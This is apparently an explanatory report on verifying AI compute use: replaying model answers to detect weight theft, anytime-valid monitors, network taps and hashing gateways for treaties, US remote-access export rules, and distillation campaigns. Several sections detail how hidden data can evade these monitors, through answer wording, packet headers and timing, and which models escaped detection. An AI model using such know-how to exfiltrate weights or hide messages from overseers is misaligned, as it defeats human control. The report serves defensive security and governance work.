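| Assumption | If it is false | How to make it more likely |
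|---|---|---|
| The checking machine runs the right code | A thief could make it approve anything | Keep the code simple and the machine isolated, or run several under separate teams |
| The log holds every answer exactly as it went out | Some answers escape the check | Use tamper-evident records and block any message that answers no request |
| Nobody can predict which answers the machine will replay | The sample no longer represents the traffic | Draw the sample at random inside protected hardware |
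| The thief can't choose or influence the seeds | An answer can match its seed and still carry data | Take the seeds from a trusted generator with a secret key |
| Data can't leave by another route | The thief doesn't need the answers | Fix the timing of replies, and control staff access and backups |

The checking machine is also a target, because it holds a copy of the weights. But it only has to report a verdict, so the company can cap its outgoing data far more tightly than it could for a server that answers customers. Protecting the machine from an intruder who has already taken over the main servers is harder. Rinberg and co-authors suggest that it could run an older version of the code, from before the break-in.

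### Adding up evidence over many answers

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token means that about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token. If a single flagged token raised the alarm, an honest service would almost certainly set it off within about a hundred answers. Rinberg and co-authors left each company to decide how to combine the evidence.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to do this. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both earlier studies as well.) Their monitor first learns from a period of trusted traffic how often an honest answer contains a mismatch, with separate rates for mismatches that rounding explains easily and those that it doesn't. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

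new score = old score × (1 + λ × (*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of the given kind and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 10 per cent and λ is 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is then

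0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. It behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, who starts with £1 and has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200. The monitor runs seven such scores for different kinds of mismatch and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. That gives a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Another 0.5 per cent covers the risk that the trusted period made honest mismatches look too rare. The total, 1 per cent, is the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

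Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open models, with 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers for each setting. They tried a thief who didn't know the seeds and a stronger one who did. The stronger thief leaked data at three rates, from 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token.

| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Thief without the seeds: median answers until the alarm | Thief with the seeds: runs caught at the low, middle and high rate |
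|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

In every run, the monitor detected the thief who did not have the seeds. An estimated less than 100 bytes had leaked by the median alarm, based on the tested rates and the average answer length. The monitor raised no alarms in the honest runs.

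Against the thief with the seeds, it did well on the first two models but almost always failed on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They had three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the other two, which made the thief harder to detect. This may be because small rounding errors change which weights such a model uses, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The question matters because most leading models are of this type.

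In the same test, the earlier rule raised an alarm in 98 to 100 per cent of the honest runs and never caught the thief without the seeds. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to choose when the rule should raise an alarm, and they chose the first token that it graded "dangerous". The leaking tokens mostly got the milder grade "suspicious", which a company could also have acted on. Still, the results show that a good bound for each token does not by itself give a usable alarm.

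The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while the questions, the model and the software stay similar to those of the trusted period. Customers' questions change all the time and companies often update their software, so the monitor would need frequent recalibration with traffic that the company knows to be clean. The test servers also handled one request at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once.

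### Getting rid of the rounding differences

If honest runs matched exactly, a single mismatch would prove that something was wrong, and an answer that matched its replay could hide no data in its words. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to give the same result however many requests the server handles together. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. The paper's own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time, on two models running on four H100s. Its results also stayed exactly the same when the model processed a finished answer in one go, as the checking machine does.

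Factors other than the number of requests can cause differences. *Vosti* (2026) also varied how the server divided up long prompts and reused earlier work, and found mismatches in the special modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

Another approach is to reproduce the server's rounding without changing how the server computes. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that a checker can reproduce ordinary runs to the last bit if it knows the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was split among chips and how many requests ran together. The first four rarely change, so the only extra information the server has to record is the number of requests at each step. Exact reproduction failed with some software for compressed weights, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

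The checker doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced 71 million intermediate values from a small Qwen model without error. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia chips. Cankaya's program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, though most of those tested gave identical results when run twice on the same setup.

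### How many answers to replay

At three to five times the speed of writing, replaying every answer would add roughly a fifth to a third to the computing that a company spends on writing them. Replaying a sample costs far less. If a share *p* of answers carries hidden data, the chance of picking at least one of them in *n* draws is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, checking 460 answers chosen at random gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does. A single such answer may prove little while rounding still blurs the comparison, so a company might want to catch 100, which takes 12,460 checks for the same chance. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in answers of 2 KB sends 500 million answers, so 12,460 is about 0.0025 per cent of a day's output. Rinberg and co-authors estimate that one checking GPU for every 200,000 that serve customers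 would be enough to detect a theft of weights.

A company may want to replay some answers anyway, because the method also finds faults. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens when a provider had swapped in a cheaper, heavily rounded version of a model. They mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks.

Replaying a sample of answers works against bulk theft because the thief has to keep going for weeks or months, but it does little to protect small secrets. An encryption key fits into one answer, and a company that replays one answer in 10,000 will almost certainly miss it. Replaying every answer would not fully solve this while honest runs of the same prompt still differ. At the fastest leak rate that mostly escaped the monitor in the October 2026 test, a service that sends 1 TB of text a day would take about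 11 months to leak 1 TB, but fewer than 20 answers to leak a 256-bit key. To protect a key, a company would need to replay every answer exactly and hold each one back until it passed.

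## Recording traffic to check how a data centre is used

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limits. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such an agreement may be politically possible only if each side can get that proof. Foreign inspectors could get it by examining everything a data centre does, but they would also see the model weights, training methods and customers' private messages. An interconnect limit avoids this by measuring only the volume of traffic, but traffic volume doesn't distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one of similar size. Network taps could provide the missing evidence by recording what passes through each cable in a form that the verifier cannot read.

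### Fingerprint now, check later

A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data, which changes completely if any of the data changes and gives no practical way to recover the data. It therefore works as a fingerprint. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, describes how two rival governments could use hashes:

1. The prover declares what its chips are doing, for example answering customers' questions with an approved model.
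2. Taps copy all the traffic in and out of a group of chips, calculate a hash for each block of data and send the verifier only the hashes. Both governments note when each hash arrives.
3. The prover keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching originals into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
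5. These computers check that the originals match the hashes, rerun the work and report only whether it was as declared.

Suppose the prover secretly ran a forbidden model in the data centre. The results would have to leave the building, and the verifier would already have a hash of every block of data that went out. The prover could not later invent innocent data with the same hash. If it handed over the real data, rerunning the approved model with the declared questions and random seeds would not reproduce it. To avoid detection, the prover would have to disguise the results as something an honest rerun would produce.

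A missing original counts as a failed check. If a rerun gives a different result, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so the mismatch leads to an investigation. Rerunning a small sample is enough because the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the declarations are false.

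The sealed computers hold the prover's secrets in readable form, so they need the tightest security in the scheme. Cankaya wants at least three sets of them, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no verdict leaves the room unless their results match. Each set can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation. A small, simple computer gives those chips the question but withholds the answer the prover claims to have sent, so a compromised chip cannot pass the test by copying it.

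Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. They let the prover show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. According to Cankaya, one system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 checks would keep one GPU busy for about four weeks, which is feasible. But these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so their results don't match the recorded answers exactly.

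### Why the prover watches the tap

The tap belongs to the verifier but sits in the prover's data centre, with access to all the traffic that passes. If someone tampered with it, it could send out stolen secrets disguised as hashes. The prover therefore gets a copy of everything the tap sends. Since the prover also has the original data, it can recalculate each hash and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

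The tap could still signal through the timing of its messages or small changes in the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment receives each hash and sends it out again on a fixed schedule. The verifier gets a copy of what that equipment sends, to make sure the prover has not altered the hashes. A verifier might also guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matches, so the two sides would have to divide the data into blocks that are too unpredictable to guess.

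Cankaya considers it close to impossible to build a single device that both governments trust, though this would be simpler. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's scheme, both sides need to trust only parts without electronics, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which they can take apart and examine.

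### Where to put the taps

The cost depends on which cables the verifier taps. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives estimates for three places:

| Place | What the traffic shows | How much the taps record | Cost of parts, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the data centre | Questions, answers, files and staff commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
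| Links to storage | Which models and training data the chips load, and which checkpoints they save | Everything, as hashes | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Links between nodes | Gradients and other intermediate results | A random sample | 0.2 to 1.5% |

The boundary is cheap because little data crosses it. Cankaya starts with a group of 256 GPUs that write 385,000 tokens a second. Chat services often send each token in a separate message, which takes about 250 bytes even for a single short word:

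385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 MB per second

A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such groups, so its answers come to roughly 600 gigabits per second. Nobody has published what else crosses the boundary of an AI data centre, so Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic. The parts to handle that much cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size. These figures leave out guards, cameras and the prover's storage. At 600 gigabits per second, the prover would have to keep about 6,500 TB a day, though most of it is repetitive packaging that would compress well.

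Nobody could record all the traffic between nodes, because one group of 256 GPUs may exchange 205 terabits per second with other groups during training. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and connecting the splitters to an optical switch, which would pass traffic from one link at a time to a recording device. The link would be chosen at random, so the prover couldn't predict which one would be recorded. The device would capture about one part in 10,000 of the traffic. That may be enough, because a training run repeats its exchanges thousands of times and a single captured gradient identifies the training step it came from. The parts would cost about $25,000 for a group of chips worth $12 million.

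Supply is a bigger obstacle than price. Cankaya calculates that fitting such taps to the world's AI chips would take about 390,000 optical switches, based on a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023, and one forecast puts 2029 production at a little over 50,000. Any treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to start with taps at the boundary and on storage links.

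### Glass and copper

An optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that a fixed share of the light, usually 5 or 10 per cent, crosses from one into the other. It needs no power or software and adds no delay. However, fast links receive little more light than they need. Measurements of Meta's equipment show that some links already receive much less light than others, and Cankaya expects that diverting a tenth of the light would noticeably increase failures across a large data centre. Splitters also don't suit the cheaper type of fibre that many clusters use over short distances, because no available amplifier can restore the faint copy of the signal. Replacing those connections accounts for much of the upper cost estimate.

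Copper wires can't be split in this way. At today's data rates, an electrical signal may lose more than 99.99 per cent of its power before it reaches the other end, and the receiver needs elaborate processing to interpret what is left. A tap would have to receive the signal, reconstruct it and send it on, which adds about 60 billionths of a second each time. Alternatively, the manufacturer could build a copying function into the switch that connects the chips. Both methods need the industry's cooperation and at least a year of work before production starts.

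This gap is growing because manufacturers are putting more chips into each copper-wired unit. Nvidia already joins 72 GPUs this way and plans racks with 576, and Cankaya thinks one of those racks could train what counts as a frontier model today. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into one pod with two-way optical connections, which are also hard to split. A whole training run could happen inside such a pod without sending traffic past any tap between pods. The verifier would then have to use the taps at the boundary and on storage links to catch the instructions going in or the finished model coming out.

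### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Hashes don't cover everything that crosses the boundary. Networks send data in packets, and each packet has a header with addresses, sequence numbers and padding. Some of these fields can contain almost any number, so a cheat could hide data in them. A cheat could also send a message by varying the time between packets. A rerun wouldn't reveal this, because nobody can say what the numbers or timing should have been.

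In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a gateway for the boundary that removes these hiding places before the data go out. The paper, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published, describes three steps:

- The gateway overwrites the free header fields with new random numbers.
- It holds packets back for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
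- It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.

Either side could hide a message in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before either side reveals its number. The gateway then combines the two numbers bit by bit, and the result is random as long as at least one side was honest. Splitters let both sides confirm that the gateway used the right numbers.

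Some ways of hiding data remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate their size for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs or, for the first two, for a single 100-gigabit link:

| Hiding place | Capacity | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 1,900 bits per second | Send a fixed number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Send them in a fixed order |
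| Wording of the model's answers | About 40 million bits per second | Make reruns exact |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Investigate unusual failure rates |

Data hidden in the wording of answers is by far the most serious problem. At 40 megabits per second, someone could smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Rinberg and co-authors estimated more than 200 days, but for a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, and these GPUs would write about 70 TB a day at full capacity. The same 40 megabits per second could instead carry 2.5 million tokens a second from a forbidden model. The gateway would therefore achieve little until reruns can reproduce honest answers exactly.

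If all these measures worked, Cankaya guesses that perhaps 100 bits per second of hidden data might still get through. That is about six tokens a second, from a cluster that writes 100 million tokens a second. At that rate, sending out a 1 TB model would take about 2,500 years, but sending out the conclusion of a secret research project would take a few minutes. The gateway does not limit hidden data going in, because customers' questions can contain anything.

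Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, a twentieth of what a single group of 256 GPUs would need. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Researchers at Rice University have already proven some of the parts with a fast device that uses a programmable network switch to clean packet headers and timing, but that device serves a single owner who trusts it.

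### What engineers have tested

Taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and European financial rules require such records. But a prover, unlike an exchange, may not want its taps to work.

Amodo Design tested the hashing step by sending artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with a 32-core processor. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. At the minimum packet size, a full link carries 595 million packets per second. The DPU, a cheaper network processor that Amodo had hoped to use, reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

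That is nearly good enough for the boundary of a data centre. The answers of 200,000 GPUs would fill only one and a half such links, and although they travel in small packets, the owner could divide them among several servers. There may be more than 10,000 links between nodes, and one server per link would take up far too much space. Amodo expects to need FPGAs there, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure for a single task. Cankaya estimates that hashing a 400-gigabit link would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA.

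The two fastest methods in Amodo's test also suit Cankaya's protocol poorly, because they calculate each fingerprint with a secret key. Amodo considers the key an advantage, since only the verifier's device could then produce a valid fingerprint. But the prover also needs the key to check the tap's output. These methods are not designed to stop someone who has the key from finding other data with the same fingerprint, so the prover could substitute such data for the originals. BLAKE3, the only method tested that is safe without a secret key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Cankaya's cost estimates assume a different keyless method, SHA-3, running on FPGAs, which Amodo has not yet tried.

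Amodo regards the choice of what to hash as the most important open question. If the prover wants to regenerate old traffic instead of storing it, the same work has to produce identical packets every time, and ordinary network software doesn't guarantee that.

Another test will combine several kinds of evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The institute's team will try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid its plans beforehand, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The equipment will measure the network traffic but not copy its contents, so this won't be a full test of Cankaya's protocol. Lucid gives the project 18 months and says the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

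According to Lucid, Amodo's own review of the field finds good progress on algorithms but much less on what is needed to use them. The review rates the secure installation of taps, the security of the computers that do the reruns, and physical security as "not on track". Nobody has yet tried to defeat the reruns.

### What other layers have to do

A 2025 report by Baker and co-authors, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. They include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices such as taps, and programmes that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Cankaya and colleagues summarise the goals that these layers have to meet, which amount to four questions:

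| Question | What taps contribute | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declarations true? | Hashes to check them against | Exact reruns of a sample |
| Do the declared jobs follow the rules? | Proof that the prover hands over the real data | Agreed rules, and software to judge what a job was for |
| Did the declared chips do anything else? | A record of what went in and out | Sealed buildings and an account of the chips' time |
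| Are there undeclared chips? | Nothing | Chip tracking, inspections and informants |

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre's chip time would be accounted for. The prover lists every job, the verifier confirms a sample, and the two then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a violation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month. If 5 per cent of them are unexplained, they could provide up to 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup>, so the account would have to cover more than 99.8 per cent of the chip-hours in a data centre of this size.

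Taps can't show what the chips did during the missing hours if the chips sent nothing out. Another check is to fill a machine's memory with random data and then request pieces of it at short notice. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly, its memory has no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for one pod, and the chips could not do other work in the meantime. Amodo has begun early experiments with the method.

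### Undeclared data centres

Even a perfect system of taps would cover only the data centres the verifier knows about. A cluster of 16 H100s, the registration limit in MIRI's draft, draws about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home, so a search for buildings that use a lot of electricity would miss it.

Larger sites are easier to find. Ansari notes that electricity meters and infrared images can reveal big clusters, and that a verifier can roughly estimate the computing done from the power used. But a weather centre may look much like an AI company by these measures, and no published study estimates how often they would raise false alarms. An owner could also divide the chips among smaller sites, as in Rahman's simulation.

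Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking the chips. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Chips that report their own location might later do some of this work. The main difficulty is the first count, because chips sold before the treaty may be anywhere and no one has a record of the smuggled ones.

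People may be the best source of information about the missing chips. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, though these would probably have the same weakness against foreign states as Rahman's rewards for informants.

Inspectors also need permission to follow up a suspicion. Under many arms treaties, one government has to accuse another before there can be a special inspection. AMC Insights (2026) warns that governments tend not to do this when the suspect has a powerful ally. It proposes a new agency that would collect data on power use, chip exports and cloud services, and could inspect automatically when the data looked abnormal. The great powers would have to accept in advance that a computer could trigger an inspection of their sites, which seems unlikely when the rate of false alarms is unknown.

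Nuclear treaties give some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, arms reduction and test bans have had no known major failures. However, their targets were in some ways easier to detect. A nuclear test sends out shock waves that a network of about 300 sensor stations can pick up, whereas a secret training run gives off only heat, much as other work in a data centre does.

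### When the prover is a powerful state

A state could cheat at a declared site by laying a cable that bypasses the taps, or by sending data over radio or the power lines. Cankaya relies on the same inspections, cameras, sensors and jamming as other designs for sealed data centres, and adds filters on the power lines. Signals that leak from equipment by accident carry data slowly. One of the fastest methods on record uses radio waves from a computer's memory and carries about 1,000 bits per second over three metres. A hidden fibre could carry hundreds of millions of times as much, so inspecting the cables carefully matters more than stopping every leak.

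A state could also replace a tap with a lookalike or break into it. The tap would then have to keep sending plausible hashes that stand up to later challenges, because the verifier would notice if any were missing. Cankaya suggests building each tap from several devices that come from different suppliers and check one another, guarding the devices from the factory onwards, and sending random samples to a laboratory.

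Cankaya's main argument is that imperfect defences are more useful against a state that wants to cheat on a treaty unnoticed than against an ordinary attacker. Such an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, but the state has to succeed every time. The argument is weaker if the state can practise on a copy of the equipment, as Cankaya acknowledges, or if it can blame a failed check on a fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how many unexplained results are too many and what further access the verifier gets at each stage, but nobody has yet worked out such a procedure.

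Encryption could also make the record useless. If the prover has the keys, it can store them with the data for a later check. But Nvidia is developing systems in which chips encrypt their traffic with keys that even the data centre's owner never sees. This protects customers and weights, but it would also prevent the prover from supplying readable originals. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that a workshop found a possible conflict between taps and the encryption that SL5 security against theft would require.

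Finally, a state can leave the agreement, send the inspectors home and unplug the taps. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, almost four years after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. A country with a large data centre could start a forbidden training run on the day it withdrew, because it would already have the chips, the software and the staff. Taps would at least make the withdrawal obvious, since the hashes would stop. The other side could then restart its own training within days. That would limit what the first state gained by leaving, but it would also end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

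## Rented computing, copied outputs and carried drives

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. It can train its own model on the answers an American model gives to paying customers, and its engineers can carry terabytes of data through an airport in their luggage. Export controls and network limits may miss all of this, because the chips stay where the seller sent them and the cables carry only permitted traffic. Detecting it requires knowing who the customers are, and the companies that rent out chips and models are in the best position to find out.

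### Asking customers who they are

Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious ones, under rules meant to stop money laundering. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI computing:

1. The government and the industry agree on an amount of computing above which the scheme applies. It should be high enough to spare everyone except developers of the most advanced models, and experts should update it as technology changes.
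2. When a customer wants more than that, the provider checks the customer's identity and keeps a record.
3. The provider tells the government about customers that match a high-risk description.
4. The government can have the provider limit or suspend the service.

The last step gives renting an advantage over selling. A sold chip works for whoever holds it, but a provider can cut off a tenant the same day. The provider can also limit how much computing a tenant gets, which gives governments an option between allowing a sale and banning it.

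Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went further. They wanted providers to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Much of this is possible without reading a customer's data, because the provider already knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long. That gives an upper limit on the size of a training run:

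operations ≤ number of chips × top speed × time

For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Traffic between nodes also helps the provider tell training from inference, for the same reason that interconnect limits can work. A customer could still divide a job among several providers, and nobody would notice unless the providers compared records.

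Ansari points out that the idea is harder to apply to inference. Few customers rent thousands of chips for months, but a model may get millions of small requests, many of them from other programs. Checking what people ask also intrudes on their privacy far more than counting the chips they rent. None of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews is adequate if the company running the model acts for a capable state.

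In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. It had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a narrower duty in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China. Whoever receives the chips must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use them remotely.

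### Why renting was legal

In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014 (see the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in another country.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai start-up had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia through a chain of legal sales.

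Some defended this arrangement because Chinese developers who rent American chips depend on companies that could later cut them off. But a provider that does not ask who its customers are cannot choose which ones to cut off.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule keeps the old distinction between a service and an export, at least formally. It controls the chips and makes the licence depend on who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the text, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details.

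| | What the rule covers |
|---|---|
| Customers | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Data centres | Any, wherever it is, that provides such customers with more than 12 million points of processing performance |
| What needs a licence | Sending or transferring advanced chips to a data centre known to be for that use, or switching chips already there to that use |
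| Exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| Existing services | The data centre must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Five countries | Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |

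The points are the scores BIS uses for chip exports, added up over all the chips. Data centres count as one if their owner has linked them to share work and data. In the rule's text, the 90 days apply to data centres that already serve the customers concerned, though Johnson described them as a grace period for chip sales under way. Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30 days.

The companies do most of the checking. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. An exporter breaks the rule if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable and choosing not to ask. BIS decides licence applications case by case. American companies in the five named countries are exempt but must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access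 to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence may lose access to future chips. This threat is much stronger for a company that wants to expand than for one that already has the chips it needs. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

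BIS did not write the rule it has to enforce. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow whom Stan quotes had never seen that happen before. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

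### What fits under the threshold

Twelve million points on BIS's scale is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. Together, the H100s perform 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at full 8-bit speed. The figures below are also based on a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

| Training run | At full speed | At 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 8 days | 19 days |
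| 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold | 11 weeks | 6 months |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, California's threshold | 2 years | 5 years |

The threshold therefore rules out training a leading model at one site in a reasonable time, but allows a good deal of research and fine-tuning. A customer might also rent amounts below the threshold from several unconnected companies, each unaware of the other rentals. Low-communication training could then link the sites, with some loss of efficiency. There is no obvious way to detect this under the rule unless somebody collects the providers' records in one place, as a full know-your-customer scheme could.

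### Moonshot's search for chips

Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, is an example of how a Chinese developer may depend on chips outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused it of breaking US export rules by using Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

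In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Days later, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

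The rule had an effect almost at once. Within the week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A single case involving one company and one data centre is weak evidence of how much computing Chinese developers will lose overall.

Developers also lose the ability to serve customers. A Chinese company with enough chips at home to train a model may not have enough to run it for millions of people, and the rule does not distinguish between training and running a model.

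### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce the same text, adjusting its weights so that the strong model's choice of each token becomes more likely. The weaker model can pick up methods of reasoning, coding style or habits in using software tools without anyone seeing the strong model's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers object when rivals do it secretly and against their terms of service.

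An egress limit does not stop distillation, because it has to let answers through. At 2 KB each, 200 million answers come to 400 GB. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day would deliver that much in under ten hours. If the answers were spread over three months, they would make up less than half a per cent of the service's traffic. Inference verification does not help either, because the answers are exactly what the model should have written and contain no hidden data.

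Nor does training on the answers take many chips. For a model with 32 billion weights and 200 million answers of 1,000 tokens, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives:

6 × 32 billion × 200 billion ≈ 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

The 758 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without a licence could do this in less than a day at 40 per cent of full speed. Creating the model that learns from the answers takes far more computing, so distillation reduces a developer's need for chips without removing it.

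### What the American developers reported in 2026

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

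*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. By September, Anthropic had counted five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (Begeek, 2026). Another campaign, linked to Moonshot, had used Claude for tasks that included analysing images from surveillance cameras.

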